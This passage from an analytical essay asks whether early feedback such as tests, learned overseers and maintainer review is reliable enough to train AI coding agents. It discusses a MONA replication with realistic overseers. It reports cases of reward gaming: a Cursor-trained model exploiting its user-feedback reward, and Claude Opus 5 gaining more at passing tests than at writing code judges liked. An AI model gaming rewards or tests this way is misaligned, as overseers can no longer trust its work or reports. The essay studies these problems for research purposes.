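That overseer had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no cheating either, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

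### Does the gap discredit early feedback?

A pessimist can argue that if feedback is unreliable even in software, where the checks are precise, it is hard to have confidence in advice on business or public policy, where results take years. OpenAI found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it had paid developers to screen, and in the successor it had recommended. When Cursor trained a model on users' reactions, the model found ways to exploit the reward. On Senior SWE-bench, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much more at passing tests than at writing code that the judges liked.

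An optimist can answer that these are faults in particular measures. Tests missed duplicated functions and ignored conventions because they never checked for them. At least in small Python projects, agents' code that had passed thorough tests of its own change was also nearly as good as human code for the next agent to build on. METR's maintainers also reviewed the patches without seeing any later consequences, and their objections show that a more capable evaluator can find many problems early that tests miss. The gap METR measured is therefore between two early judgements.

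That last point is the strongest argument for optimism, but it depends on the maintainers being right. Their objections are partly forecasts that the code will cause trouble, and nobody has checked those forecasts. If the forecasts are accurate, a copy of the maintainers' judgement that took less effort to obtain would be a valuable training reward. If the objections are mostly matters of taste, part of the gap has no later consequences.

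Public projects can't show whether maintainers' judgments predict later trouble, because rejected patches never enter the codebase. Researchers would have to merge rejected patches into a private copy, continue development on top of them, and check whether they cause more trouble than accepted ones. SWE-Maintain already has much of the infrastructure for this experiment, but working code rarely caused failures there, so the experiment would need to be considerably larger.
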